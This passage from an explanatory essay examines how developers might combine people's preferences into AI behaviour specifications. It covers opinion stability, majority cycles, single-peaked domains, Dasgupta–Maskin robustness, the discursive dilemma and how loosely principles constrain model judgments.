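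OpenAI had reported much less stability from its ten grants. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. The report gives no figures and does not distinguish people who reconsidered from people who answered carelessly.

### General principles and particular cases

The PRISM statements were general, and difficult cases seem to produce less stable answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, including six cases that appeared twice. The researchers analysed answers from the 404 people who passed attention checks and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

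On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so when the facts conflicted. The least consistent people also became harder to predict over time. For them, models trained on one session made significantly more errors on later questions in three of the four comparisons.

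A developer would want to respect some of these changes, such as those made after more thought, and ignore others, such as those made because someone was tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone do not reveal why a person changed their answer, and recommend that researchers also ask for reasons.

The kidney results are weaker evidence of stable preferences than the 92% in PRISM-X, even though people gave their usual answer between 80% and 94% of the time. The kidney choices had to stay the same for only days, while the general statements in PRISM-X had lasted two years. Each kidney question also offered only two patients, so even someone who tossed a coin would match their own most frequent answer at least half the time.

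People can also keep endorsing a general principle while changing their minds about what it requires. Two people may both want an AI system to be honest and kind but disagree about what it should tell a dying patient who asks about their chances. Two populations that endorse the same principle may likewise want different behaviour. To find out whether they do, a developer would have to ask both populations about the same cases as well as the principle.

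The strongest agreement in OpenAI's grant report concerned general guidelines. One team, Collective Dialogues, developed policies for AI assistants with US participants. Every guideline, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. The team had designed its process to find proposals with support across groups, so the result shows that such proposals exist but is much weaker evidence that the parties agree in general. Each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced outcomes they strongly opposed.

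Participants expected their own guidelines to need revision. An average of 85% supported a clause saying the policy should be expanded and updated regularly as new issues arose and AI became more capable.

### Changing the jury and changing the rule

A developer that knew exactly how a new population's values differed would still need to know whether the difference changed the outcome of a vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) explores this with a system that can replace its voters as values change.

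The system starts by learning a small set of scoring functions, v₁ to v_K, from many people's comparisons of responses. Each function captures one way in which preferences vary. The system then describes person n by K weights, and that person's reward model for a response x is

Rₙ(x) = wₙ₁v₁(x) + … + wₙ_Kv_K(x).

Suppose v₁ measures how far a response shows care for others and v₂ how far it defers to authority. Someone with weights of 1.2 and −0.4 likes responses that show care and mildly dislikes deferential ones. A language model drafts several responses to a user's request, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. If values later change, the developer asks new people a few questions and fits only their weights. The scoring functions stay the same, so an update takes much less work than retraining.

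Freedman tried this with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman built them without historical surveys, deciding by hand how much weight each century's jurors would typically give to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Three-quarters of the 16th-century jurors, for instance, were "traditionalists" who cared a great deal about authority and purity. The verdicts therefore show how a vote responds when the values behind it change by a known amount, but they are not evidence of what anybody wanted in 1550.

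The juries voted on three questions, each with ten possible responses. Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 from each century, and another 200 that mixed the centuries equally, and applied four voting rules: plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland's method, which picks the response that wins the most pairwise majority votes. The table shows which response won most often, identified by its number.

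| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 under plurality and runoff, 8 under Borda and Copeland |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9, but 1 under Borda | 4 under plurality and runoff, 6 under Borda and Copeland |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 under plurality and runoff, 4 under Borda and Copeland | 3 |

The choice of jury affected the result on every question. On gender equality and marriage, juries from the three centuries chose three different responses whichever rule Freedman used. On witchcraft, the 16th- and 20th-century juries chose the same response, and the 21st-century jury chose a different one. The rule mattered less when all the jurors came from one century. All four rules then produced the same winner in seven of nine cases, compared with one of three for mixed juries.

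In both mixed cases where the rules disagreed, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th century's favourite, while Borda and Copeland chose the 20th century's. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors had very similar rankings, so their first choices were concentrated on one response. The 20th-century favourite was probably an acceptable lower choice for many jurors, which counts for more under Borda and Copeland. If a developer adds new groups to an old sample, the choice of rule could decide the result even if it made no difference before. The experiment used three questions and invented jurors, so it cannot show how often this would happen with real people.

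Freedman also proves a limit on how outdated a jury can become if the developer keeps recruiting. Describe the values of a population by its members' weights, scaled so that only their relative sizes matter. The distance between two populations is then the average amount by which weights would have to move to turn one population into the other. Suppose this distance grows by at most δ in each period, and the jury consists of equal numbers of people recruited in each of the last ω periods. The delay then adds an error of at most

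(ω − 1)δ / 2.

With one group of recruits a year for five years, the jurors' answers are two years old on average, so the error from delay is at most two years' worth of change. Estimating each juror's weights and having a limited number of jurors add further error. Dropping the earliest recruits sooner reduces the delay but leaves a smaller jury, which is less likely to be representative.

To use the formula, a developer would have to know how fast values change. The formula also covers only changes that the original scoring functions can express, so it would miss a new concern that none of them captured. Even a jury very close to the current population can choose a different winner, because a single changed ranking can create or remove a majority cycle.

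## When does majority voting work, and what breaks it?

In the political advice example, one person out of 23 could create or remove a majority cycle. Other groups cannot produce a cycle, however many people are on each side, because nobody in them holds certain rankings. Majority voting is dependable in such a group until people with those rankings join.

### Two theorems about unrestricted preferences

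Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all five of his conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the condition that a rule must always return a consistent ranking, because some sets of individual rankings produce cycles.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a companion theorem in the 1970s about rules that pick one winner. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, then either one person dictates the result or, for some combination of rankings, someone can get a result they prefer by misreporting theirs. In their survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) consider this theorem perhaps more of a problem for voting than Arrow's. A developer that announces how it will combine people's answers may give those who understand the rule a reason to exaggerate.

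Both theorems assume a universal domain, in which participants may hold any preference. They leave open whether some rule works for every profile that a particular group would actually submit. If the organisers have good reason to think that nobody holds certain rankings, they can restrict the domain, and some rules then meet all the other conditions of both theorems. But a restricted domain is an assumption about the people who vote, so a change in the population can make it false.

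### Options on a line

The economist Duncan Black described the best-known restriction in 1948. Suppose a developer asks how strongly a medical assistant should warn its users, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people probably have a favourite level and like other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Black called such preferences single-peaked. All the options lie on one line, which is the same for everyone, and each person prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of their favourite, or peak. People can rank options on opposite sides either way, so someone whose peak is 4 may prefer 7 to 3 or 3 to 7.

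With an odd number of people, the median peak beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Suppose five people's favourite levels are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. The three people who want 4, 7 and 9 prefer 4 to any lower level, and the three who want 1, 2 and 4 prefer it to any higher level. So 4 is the Condorcet winner, and the organisers can find it without asking for full rankings. Black's condition also rules out cycles among the remaining options.

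The median gives nobody a reason to lie either. The person who wants 7 would like a result above 4, but reporting 10 leaves the median at 4, and reporting anything below 4 lowers it. Hervé Moulin proved a more general result in 1980, which *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) restates. He considered rules that treat everyone alike, never pick an option when everyone prefers another, and never reward a false report. When n people have single-peaked preferences, these are exactly the rules that take the median of the n people's peaks and n − 1 fixed votes that the organisers choose in advance.

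For the five people above, the organisers would add four fixed votes. If they put two at 0 and two at 10, the fixed votes cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. A developer that wanted to err towards caution could put one at 0 and three at 10, which would raise the result to 7 and still give people no reason to lie.

The result about honesty holds under some weaker versions of Black's condition, but not all. Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, consider people who may rank three or more neighbouring options in the middle of the line in almost any order. This could happen if people agree about the extremes of a scale but judge the moderate options by something else, such as tone. In a broad class of such cases, no rule can treat all voters alike, depend only on their favourites, and never reward a false report.

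### Which rankings make a cycle possible

Majority voting can also avoid cycles when preferences don't fit a shared line. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen described a more general condition, value restriction. It requires that any three options include at least one that nobody ranks first of the three, or that nobody ranks second, or that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle option of the three last. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) gives the French presidential election of 2002 as a different case. Polls suggested that nearly everybody ranked the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen first or last among the three main candidates, rather than second. This pattern also prevents cycles, even though voters were deeply divided over him.

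To see why, sort the six possible rankings of three options into two sets:

- x y z, y z x and z x y
- x z y, z y x and y x z

Suppose one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so somebody must prefer x to y and y to z, which gives the ranking x y z. By the same reasoning, somebody holds y z x and somebody holds z x y. A cycle in the opposite direction requires the other three rankings, x z y, z y x and y x z. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, leaving exact ties aside, majority rule is sure to produce a winner if and only if, for every three options, each of these two sets of three rankings contains one that nobody holds. This is equivalent to Sen's condition.

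A group that fails the condition may still avoid a cycle. When one of the 23 people changed their mind, balance became the Condorcet winner even though the group held all six rankings. It won only because of how many people held each ranking.

The conditions for this guarantee are harder to meet as the number of options grows. A line with three options permits four of the six possible rankings, but a line with ten permits only 512 of about 3.6 million. Other structures permit only somewhat more rankings. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest set of rankings of six options that excludes cycles contains 45 of the 720.

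Organisers can guarantee a winner more easily if they do not also need a consistent ranking of the other options. Suppose everybody ranks a balanced response first or second, and may rank the others in any order. The balanced response then beats each rival unless a majority puts that rival first, in which case the rival beats everything. With an odd number of people there is therefore always a Condorcet winner, although the losing responses may form a cycle. With ten responses, a fifth of all possible rankings fit this pattern. Organisers can reasonably hope for it where most people can live with a compromise, but a new group that dislikes the compromise would remove the guarantee.

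### How two newcomers can create a cycle

Suppose seven people rank three ways a medical assistant could handle a difficult question: (a) answer in full, (b) answer with warnings, or (c) refer the user to a doctor. Four people rank the options a, b, c and three rank them b, c, a. All seven rankings are single-peaked on the line a–b–c, since nobody ranks b last. Option a beats each of the others by 4 to 3, so it is the Condorcet winner.

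Two people who rank the options c, a, b then join. They most want the assistant to refer users to a doctor, but if it does answer, they want a full answer, because they think warnings only confuse people. This view is reasonable, but it does not fit the line. The table compares them with two newcomers who also favour c but rank b second.

| Group | a against b | b against c | a against c | Outcome |
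| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original seven | a wins 4–3 | b wins 7–0 | a wins 4–3 | a is the Condorcet winner |
| Plus two who rank c, b, a | b wins 5–4 | b wins 7–2 | c wins 5–4 | b is the Condorcet winner |
| Plus two who rank c, a, b | a wins 6–3 | b wins 7–2 | c wins 5–4 | Cycle |

If the newcomers rank c, b, a, majority rule works as intended, and the result changes because the group now wants something different. If they rank c, a, b, majority rule produces no winner, even though none of the original seven changed their mind. Reordering the options along the line would not make the preferences single-peaked, because that requires a middle option that nobody ranks last, and each option is now somebody's last choice. The newcomers' favourite is c in both cases, so a developer that asked only for favourites could not tell whether majority rule had produced a different winner or none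 at all.

People leaving a single-peaked group cannot create a majority cycle because, as Elkind and colleagues explain, removing voters or options from a single-peaked profile leaves it single-peaked. If the group isn't single-peaked, departures can create a cycle. Suppose two people rank a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a and one ranks c, a, b. Then a beats b and ties with c. If one of the first two people leaves, the remaining three rankings produce a cycle.

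A developer can check for a shared line using an algorithm, presented by Elkind and colleagues, that determines whether any line fits a set of rankings. Its running time is proportional to the amount of data. If the users change, the developer would need to test the old and new samples together, because each sample might fit a different line.

The survey also cites several studies that suggest cycles are rare in real elections. This is perhaps only slightly reassuring for AI, because election candidates often stand at familiar positions between left and right, while a language model's responses can differ in tone, length, caution and political content at once.

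### How majority rule compares with other rules

Dasgupta and Maskin asked which voting rule works for the widest range of domains. They required five properties:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the rule does not pick y when x is available.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which ranking.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike, whatever their names.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if x wins, x still wins after the organisers remove some other option.
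- Decisiveness: the rule picks exactly one winner, except for a few special splits such as exact ties.

A rule "works well" on a domain if it has all five properties there. The independence condition comes from John Nash and differs somewhat from Arrow's condition on pairs. The model assumes a very large population, so exact ties can be ignored.

They prove that majority rule works well on every domain where some voting rule does. They also prove that if another rule ever picks a different winner from majority rule, ties aside, on a domain where majority rule works well, then there is some domain where majority rule works well and the other rule does not.

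The proof of the first part shows that no rule with these properties works well on a domain that contains a cycle. Suppose a rule did work well on a domain containing the rankings x y z, y z x and z x y. Divide the population into equal groups, and suppose the rule picks z over x when one group prefers x and all the others prefer z. Now let group 1 hold x y z, group 2 hold y z x, and everyone else hold z x y.

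The rule cannot pick x, because x would then still win after the organisers removed y, although only group 1 prefers it to z. It cannot pick y either, because y would then beat x with only group 2's support. So it must pick z, and z must still beat y when x is removed, even though two groups prefer y. By repeated use of the same argument, an option still wins with three groups against it, then four, and eventually with only one group in its favour, which contradicts the starting assumption. Starting from a rule that sides with the single group leads to the same contradiction.

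The original seven people show how another rule can fail where majority rule works. Under the Borda count, b wins with 10 points to 8 for a and 3 for c. If the organisers remove c, a wins by 4 points to 3, so Borda violates independence. Plurality picks a whether or not c is available. Dasgupta and Maskin identify the domains on which each rule works well:

| Rule | What must hold for every three options | Most rankings allowed, out of six |
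| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | Each of the two sets lacks at least one ranking | 4 |
| Plurality, or a runoff between the top two | Nobody ranks one of the options first | 4 |
| Borda | Everybody puts one of the options in the same place | 2 |

Markström, Riis and Zhou (2024) point out in *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* that under the conditions for plurality and Borda, at most two options in the entire list can be anybody's favourite. In OpenAI's 2025 study, for example, participants ranked four responses to each prompt. Once three of those responses had each been somebody's first choice, neither rule was guaranteed to satisfy independence. This also matters for reward models, because their scores follow the Borda count under idealised conditions. Borda's condition is also stricter on the number of different rankings, allowing at most 32 for ten options,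 compared with 512 for plurality.

The theorem does not show that majority rule will work for a particular new population. Dasgupta and Maskin also use Arrow's theorem to prove that no rule works well on the universal domain. Majority rule produces no winner for the nine people in the cycle, and its success on other domains does not help the developer choose. A rule that works on more domains also does not necessarily work more often, because real populations may cluster in the domains where it fails.

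A developer could pick the Condorcet winner when there is one and use Borda scores as a backup when there is not. This combined rule behaves like majority rule wherever majority rule works well, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer plain majority voting.

The case for majority rule also depends heavily on the independence condition. If that condition is dropped, Borda and plurality satisfy the other four on every domain. Maskin, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, argues that Arrow's version of independence is too strict, partly because it forces a rule to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Markström and colleagues report that Borda satisfies his weaker version without any restriction on preferences, at least in a model with a very large population. A developer that cares about the strength of preferences could therefore reasonably choose Borda despite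 the 2008 theorem.

Neutrality may also be the wrong requirement for revising a specification. An organisation might want to keep the existing text unless support for a change is overwhelming, as the United States does with its constitution. According to Dasgupta and Maskin, if one drops neutrality and requires consistent tie-breaking, the most robust rule is unanimity with an order of precedence. If the current text comes first in that order, one person's opposition is enough to block a change. The rule therefore almost never changes the text, which is the main reason it is robust to newcomers.

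Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, later added a sixth requirement to the original five, that no individual or coalition can gain by misreporting preferences. On any domain where some rule meets all six, majority rule is the only one that does.

### Extreme views and unknown rankings

Asking people for their favourite option is easier than asking them for a full ranking, and Nakada and Yoshimura study which rules work with favourites alone. They assume that an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, and they call each person's favourite a peak. A rule is peak-robust if no option it chooses could lose a majority vote to an option it rejects, under any single-peaked rankings consistent with the reported peaks. They also require the result to stay the same when only the lowest and highest peaks change.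 Choosing the median peak is the only rule that meets both requirements and never picks an option when there is another that everyone prefers.

In the example with peaks at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, moving the highest peak from 9 to 10 would raise the average but leave the median at 4. Nakada and Yoshimura use a weaker form of peak-robustness and some further conditions to obtain rules that choose a range. The organisers ignore a fixed number of peaks at each end and accept every position from the lowest remaining peak to the highest. With nine people and two peaks ignored at each end, the range runs from the third-lowest peak to the third-highest. A developer could use such a range to limit how far users may adjust the assistant's behaviour.

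These rules also respond gradually to new people whose preferences fit the line. Two newcomers can move the median no further than the next existing peak. This limit no longer holds if the newcomers' preferences do not fit the line, and a developer could not detect that from their favourites alone. Among the nine people in the medical cycle, four favour a, three favour b and two favour c, so the median favourite on the line a–b–c is b. A developer that collected only favourites would choose b, although the group prefers a to b by 6 to 3.

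### Options that differ in more than one way

Many decisions about AI behaviour involve several scales at once. Suppose an assistant can give warnings at any strength from 0 to 4, and can tailor its answers to the user to any degree from 0 to 4. Three people have these favourites, and each prefers whichever package is closer to their own in straight-line distance:

| Person | Warnings | Tailoring |
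| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |

The median is 0 on each scale, so voting on each scale separately would produce (0, 0), with neither warnings nor tailoring. But persons 2 and 3 prefer (2, 2) to (0, 0), because (2, 2) is about 2.8 units from each of their favourites and (0, 0) is 4 units away. Persons 1 and 2 prefer (2, 0) to (2, 2), because (2, 0) is 2 units from each of their favourites. Persons 1 and 3 prefer (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the majority preferences form a cycle.

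No other package would be stable either. If a package is not on the straight line through two people's favourites, moving it directly towards that line brings it closer to both of them. The three favourites form a triangle, so no package is on all three of these lines, and two of the three people can always find another package they both prefer.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that a group must meet strict conditions to avoid this problem. In the standard case with an odd number of voters, a package can beat all others only if it is some voter's favourite and the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move it in opposite directions. Adding two newcomers who do not form such a pair would usually break this condition.

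The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other, even to one that everybody likes less than the starting point. This holds when people judge packages by distance, as in the example, and no package beats all others. Whoever chooses which packages to compare, and in what order, could therefore have great influence over the result. The theorem does not show that real groups follow such sequences.

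Rubinstein (1980) notes in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* that a society without a stable majority outcome might keep changing its decisions indefinitely. The same could happen to a developer that holds a yearly vote between its current specification and one alternative. In the three-person example, the specification could move from (0, 0) to (2, 2), then to (2, 0), and back to (0, 0). Each change would have two-thirds support, and an observer might easily mistake the cycle for users changing their minds.

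Extending Black's condition to several dimensions does not restore the guarantee. Elkind and colleagues prove that with d dimensions, any profile with at most

2^(2^(d−1))

options satisfies one version of multidimensional single-peakedness. For two dimensions, the limit is four options, and for three dimensions it is 16. Any set of rankings of the four responses in OpenAI's study would therefore count as single-peaked in two dimensions, including rankings that produce a cycle.

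### Deliberation and people who did not take part

Discussion might help people agree on one line along which to order the options. They may still disagree about the medical assistant, for example, but come to agree that the main issue is how much risk users should be free to take. Each of them can then place the options along that line. Theorists call this agreement about the question, rather than the answer, meta-agreement.

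List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* using deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they learn about and discuss an issue. Such a poll usually gathers around 500 people chosen to represent the whole population, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. List and colleagues found that preferences came closer to being single-peaked after deliberation. The change was greater on issues of low public salience and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about the answer did not fully explain the change.

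Cycles become less likely as a group's rankings get closer to single-peaked, but they can still occur. One measure of closeness is the largest share of the group whose rankings fit a common line. In the medical example, this share is seven out of nine, or 78%, and there is still a cycle.

It is also unclear whether meta-agreement explains the change, or whether organisers should want meta-agreement at all. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that it demands a great deal of participants and leaves little room for pluralism. For example, one person may see the medical question as a matter of users' freedom and another as a matter of doctors' responsibility. Pressing them to use a single scale could hide a real disagreement. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) reports simulations in which deliberation brought people closer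 to single-plateaued preferences, where someone can have several equally good favourites. The paper argues that the usual explanation through meta-agreement does not extend to these preferences.

A more serious difficulty for developers is that the wider public has not read the briefing or joined the discussion. Even if discussion gives 500 participants a common line and their vote has a clear winner, the same vote among all the assistant's users may produce a cycle. The gains were larger on low-salience issues, so the gap between participants and the public may be wider on them too. These issues probably include many detailed questions about how an AI system should behave.

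More recent evidence also suggests that a developer cannot easily predict what other users would think after deliberating. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two online deliberative polls across 32 countries, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. It measured how well people's order on the answer scale was preserved between the first survey and the second. Deliberation changed this order more than answering the surveys alone did on 97% of opinion questions in the larger poll and 93% in the smaller one. People therefore did not all move in the same direction by the same amount, so a developer could not reproduce the effect by adding the participants' average change to everyone else's answers.

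Supporters of deliberative polls can reply that the result deserves respect because it represents what the public would think with better information. That may be a good reason to adopt it, but it relies on a prediction about people who have not deliberated, and majority rule's guarantee does not cover them. A developer could test the prediction by asking a new sample of users to rank the same options before and after a discussion, then checking whether their rankings fit the original participants' line.

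## Can people accept each principle and still reject what the principles imply?

Majority cycles arise when people rank several answers to one question, but a specification answers many questions, and its answers have to be consistent with one another. Majorities can accept each of its principles and still reject a decision that follows from them, even when every participant's own views are consistent.

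### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only that the contract was valid, and one accepts only that the defendant's conduct was a breach. If the court votes on the two points separately, each passes two to one and the defendant is liable, but if it votes directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one.

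Lawyers use the term "doctrinal paradox" for this conflict between two ways of counting. List and Pettit treat it as an example of a more general problem, the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. Mongin (2012) insists that the paradox and the dilemma are separate problems, and traces the later theory to the dilemma.

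The same thing can happen to a specification. Suppose a user asks a medical assistant how to take an illegal drug more safely, and the developer holds a vote on three statements:

- P: requests of this kind are legitimate.
- Q: the assistant should answer legitimate requests in full.
- R: the assistant should answer this request in full.

Everyone agrees that R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. The participants fall into three groups. These groups make up different shares of the consulted population and of the people who use the assistant a year later.

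| Group | P | Q | R | Share of those consulted | Share of later users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters | yes | yes | yes | 60% | 30% |
| Cautious | yes | no | no | 20% | 35% |
| Doubters | no | yes | no | 20% | 35% |

Among those consulted, 80% accept P, 80% accept Q and 60% accept R, so the majority view is consistent. Among the later users, 65% accept P and 65% accept Q, but only 30% accept R. A specification that followed the later users' majority view on all three would call the request legitimate, require full answers to legitimate requests, and forbid a full answer to this one.

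The result on R changed because most people now oppose a full answer, but the contradiction is a failure of the rule. It arose even though nobody held a new combination of views.

Support for each principle may not show how close a group is to this point. If 80% accept each of two principles, at least 60% must accept both. If 65% accept each, anywhere from 30% to 65% could accept both. A developer that recorded only the totals for P and Q could not tell whether a majority accepted what P and Q imply together.

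### What List and Pettit proved

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgments can satisfy three conditions and always give a rational collective result. The first condition, universal domain, requires the rule to work for any rational sets of judgments people might hold. The second, anonymity, requires the result to be the same regardless of who holds which judgments. The third, systematicity, requires the group's judgment on a statement to depend only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

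A person or group is "rational" here if, for every statement, they accept either it or its negation but not both, and they accept whatever follows from the other statements they accept. The theorem requires at least two people and a list containing two independent statements, the statement that both are true, and the negation of each of these three.

The proof for three people uses the same pattern of views as the court. One person accepts P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Accepting none is also a contradiction, because a group that rejects "not both P and Q" must accept both P and Q, which it has also rejected.

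For a larger odd number of people, List and Pettit add pairs in which one person accepts both principles and the other rejects both, so the three statements still have equal support. With an even number, they can make "both" and "not both" tie, so the group would again have to accept both statements or neither.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies this theory to AI by interpreting training on a constitution as combining judgments about principles and their applications. It raises the questions of whose principles count, which conflicts matter and how to break ties.

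Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit call it demanding. A developer may have good reason to treat a vote on a general principle differently from a vote on a single request about drugs. The most practical remedies drop this condition.

### When participants fit on one line

Majority voting works for groups whose disagreements have a simple structure. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls a group unidimensionally aligned if its members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The dividing point can vary by statement. This condition orders the people, perhaps from the most permissive to the most cautious, whereas single-peakedness orders the options.

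With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is in the majority on every statement. Majority voting therefore produces that person's entire set of judgments, which is consistent because one person holds it. List also proves that, for groups like this, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives rational results, apart from ties.

Supporters, cautious participants and doubters cannot form such a line, because it has only two ends and all three groups would need one. Doubters would need an end because only they reject P, cautious participants because only they reject Q, and supporters because only they accept R.

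The people consulted also fail the condition, although their majority judgments are consistent. As List points out, the condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Supporters made up more than half of that group, so their views prevailed on every statement. When their share fell, consistency was no longer guaranteed.

Such a change in shares would not cause a contradiction in an aligned group. Suppose the later users include no doubters, and 35% of them instead reject both principles. Supporters, cautious participants and these opponents do form a line. Majorities accept P but reject Q and R, as the cautious participants do. Changing the shares of these three groups may change whose view prevails, but it cannot produce a contradiction unless doubters join.

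List also allows statements about unrelated subjects to have separate lines, as long as they share no underlying statements. This may help less with a specification than it seems to, because a broad principle such as Q is relevant to legitimate requests on every subject.

### Voting on principles, cases or priorities

A developer that wants to remove the contradiction has to set aside at least one majority judgment, and the choice determines what the assistant does. For the later users, the main remedies give these results:

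| Method | P | Q | R | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on the principles and derive the case | accept | accept | accept | The 70% majority against R |
| Vote on the case and infer the principles | undecided | undecided | reject | A clear reason to apply to other cases |
| Give R priority, then P, then Q | accept | reject | reject | The 65% majority for Q |
| Give R priority, then Q, then P | reject | accept | reject | The 65% majority for P |
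| Require more than two-thirds support | undecided | undecided | reject | An answer to every question |

Voting on principles gives the assistant general guidance, but the winning principles can together require behaviour that nobody wants. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two to one, yet all three oppose the sacrifice. *Collective Constitutional AI* used a version of this method, in which participants voted on general statements and the model applied them to each case.

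Voting on cases respects people's views about the behaviour itself but does not show their reasons. The 70% who oppose a full answer include equal numbers who think the request is illegitimate and who think even legitimate requests sometimes need a guarded reply. If another user asked something that everyone considered legitimate, the first group would want a full answer and the second might not. The developer could not work out which principle to write down from a vote on the drug question alone.

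More cases and written reasons would help, but the choice of cases also affects which principles emerge. Bell and colleagues point out that principles a model already follows well will seldom appear in people's reasons for preferring one response to another. If the model never insults anyone, few raters will explain that they chose a response because it was polite. A developer could then omit a principle that people care about, because people rating the old model's responses had no reason to mention it.

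In the table's two priority rows, the developer settles the statements one at a time, following the majority unless earlier decisions already determine the answer. This keeps the specification consistent, but whoever chooses the order also chooses which majority is overruled. List and Pettit observe that people often disagree about what to treat as a premise. One person may reason from principles to the drug question, while another may start with a firm view on the drug question and revise the principles to fit it.

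A high threshold avoids contradictions by leaving some questions open. If there are k statements, counting a statement and its negation as one, the group adopts a judgment only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then oppose each adopted judgment. Even if nobody opposes more than one, the opponents add up to less than the whole group, so at least one person accepts every adopted judgment and the judgments must be consistent.

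For P, Q and R, this means more than two-thirds support, and only the rejection of R has that much. For the 75 principles in the constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI*, it means more than 98.6%, and adding specific cases would raise the threshold further. This guarantee covers the worst possible pattern of views, so a lower threshold might work well in practice. But broad support for each principle does not show that the same people accept what the principles jointly require.

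A group can also give someone authority to resolve contradictions, as companies do with their directors. OpenAI's reviewers had a similar power over the proposals from its public consultation. This works as long as participants are willing to accept that person's judgment over their own.

### Applying principles to new situations

List and Pettit's theorem assumes that everyone knows what follows from what, but the principles in real specifications are much less precise. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" do not logically determine how to answer a question about illegal drugs, so somebody has to decide how far each applies and which matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the freedom to make these decisions "alignment discretion".

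Researchers took pairs of responses that people had compared in two public datasets and had GPT-4o judge which response better followed each of the 21 principles that the organisers of *Collective Constitutional AI* had supplied at the start. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In some of the remaining pairs, no principle favoured one response over the other, so the principles gave no guidance there either.

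Even when the principles did not conflict, people often chose against them. They did so in 28.9% of these cases in one dataset built to train models to avoid harm. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That seems too harsh, because the raters had not been asked to follow these 21 principles and may have had other reasons. GPT-4o may also have misread some principles. The figure is better evidence that a short list leaves out much of what people consider than that the raters were careless.

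The conflicts also show why a fixed order of priority might not match people's judgments. In the same dataset, raters tended to favour rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism over being helpful or obedient, but they did not favour any principle in every conflict, so a fixed order would have contradicted some of their judgments.

Models did not reliably weigh the principles as people did. Buyl and colleagues inferred an order of priority from each model's choices and compared it with the raters' order. On the harm dataset, GPT-4o ordered 35% of pairs of principles differently from the raters, and DeepSeek-V3 ordered 53% differently. Reward models trained on the raters' choices came closer, at 14% and 21%, but the language models then trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44%. Buyl and colleagues tested few models, all of them older, but the result is a good reason to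 check priorities after training as well as before.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested more directly whether a list of principles determines a decision. They inferred principles from three datasets of human preferences, then used them to choose between responses in two ways. In one method, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. The other method applied each principle separately and chose the response that most of them favoured. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time. When different models judged which response a single principle favoured, they agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78%, which left much of the disagreement in place.

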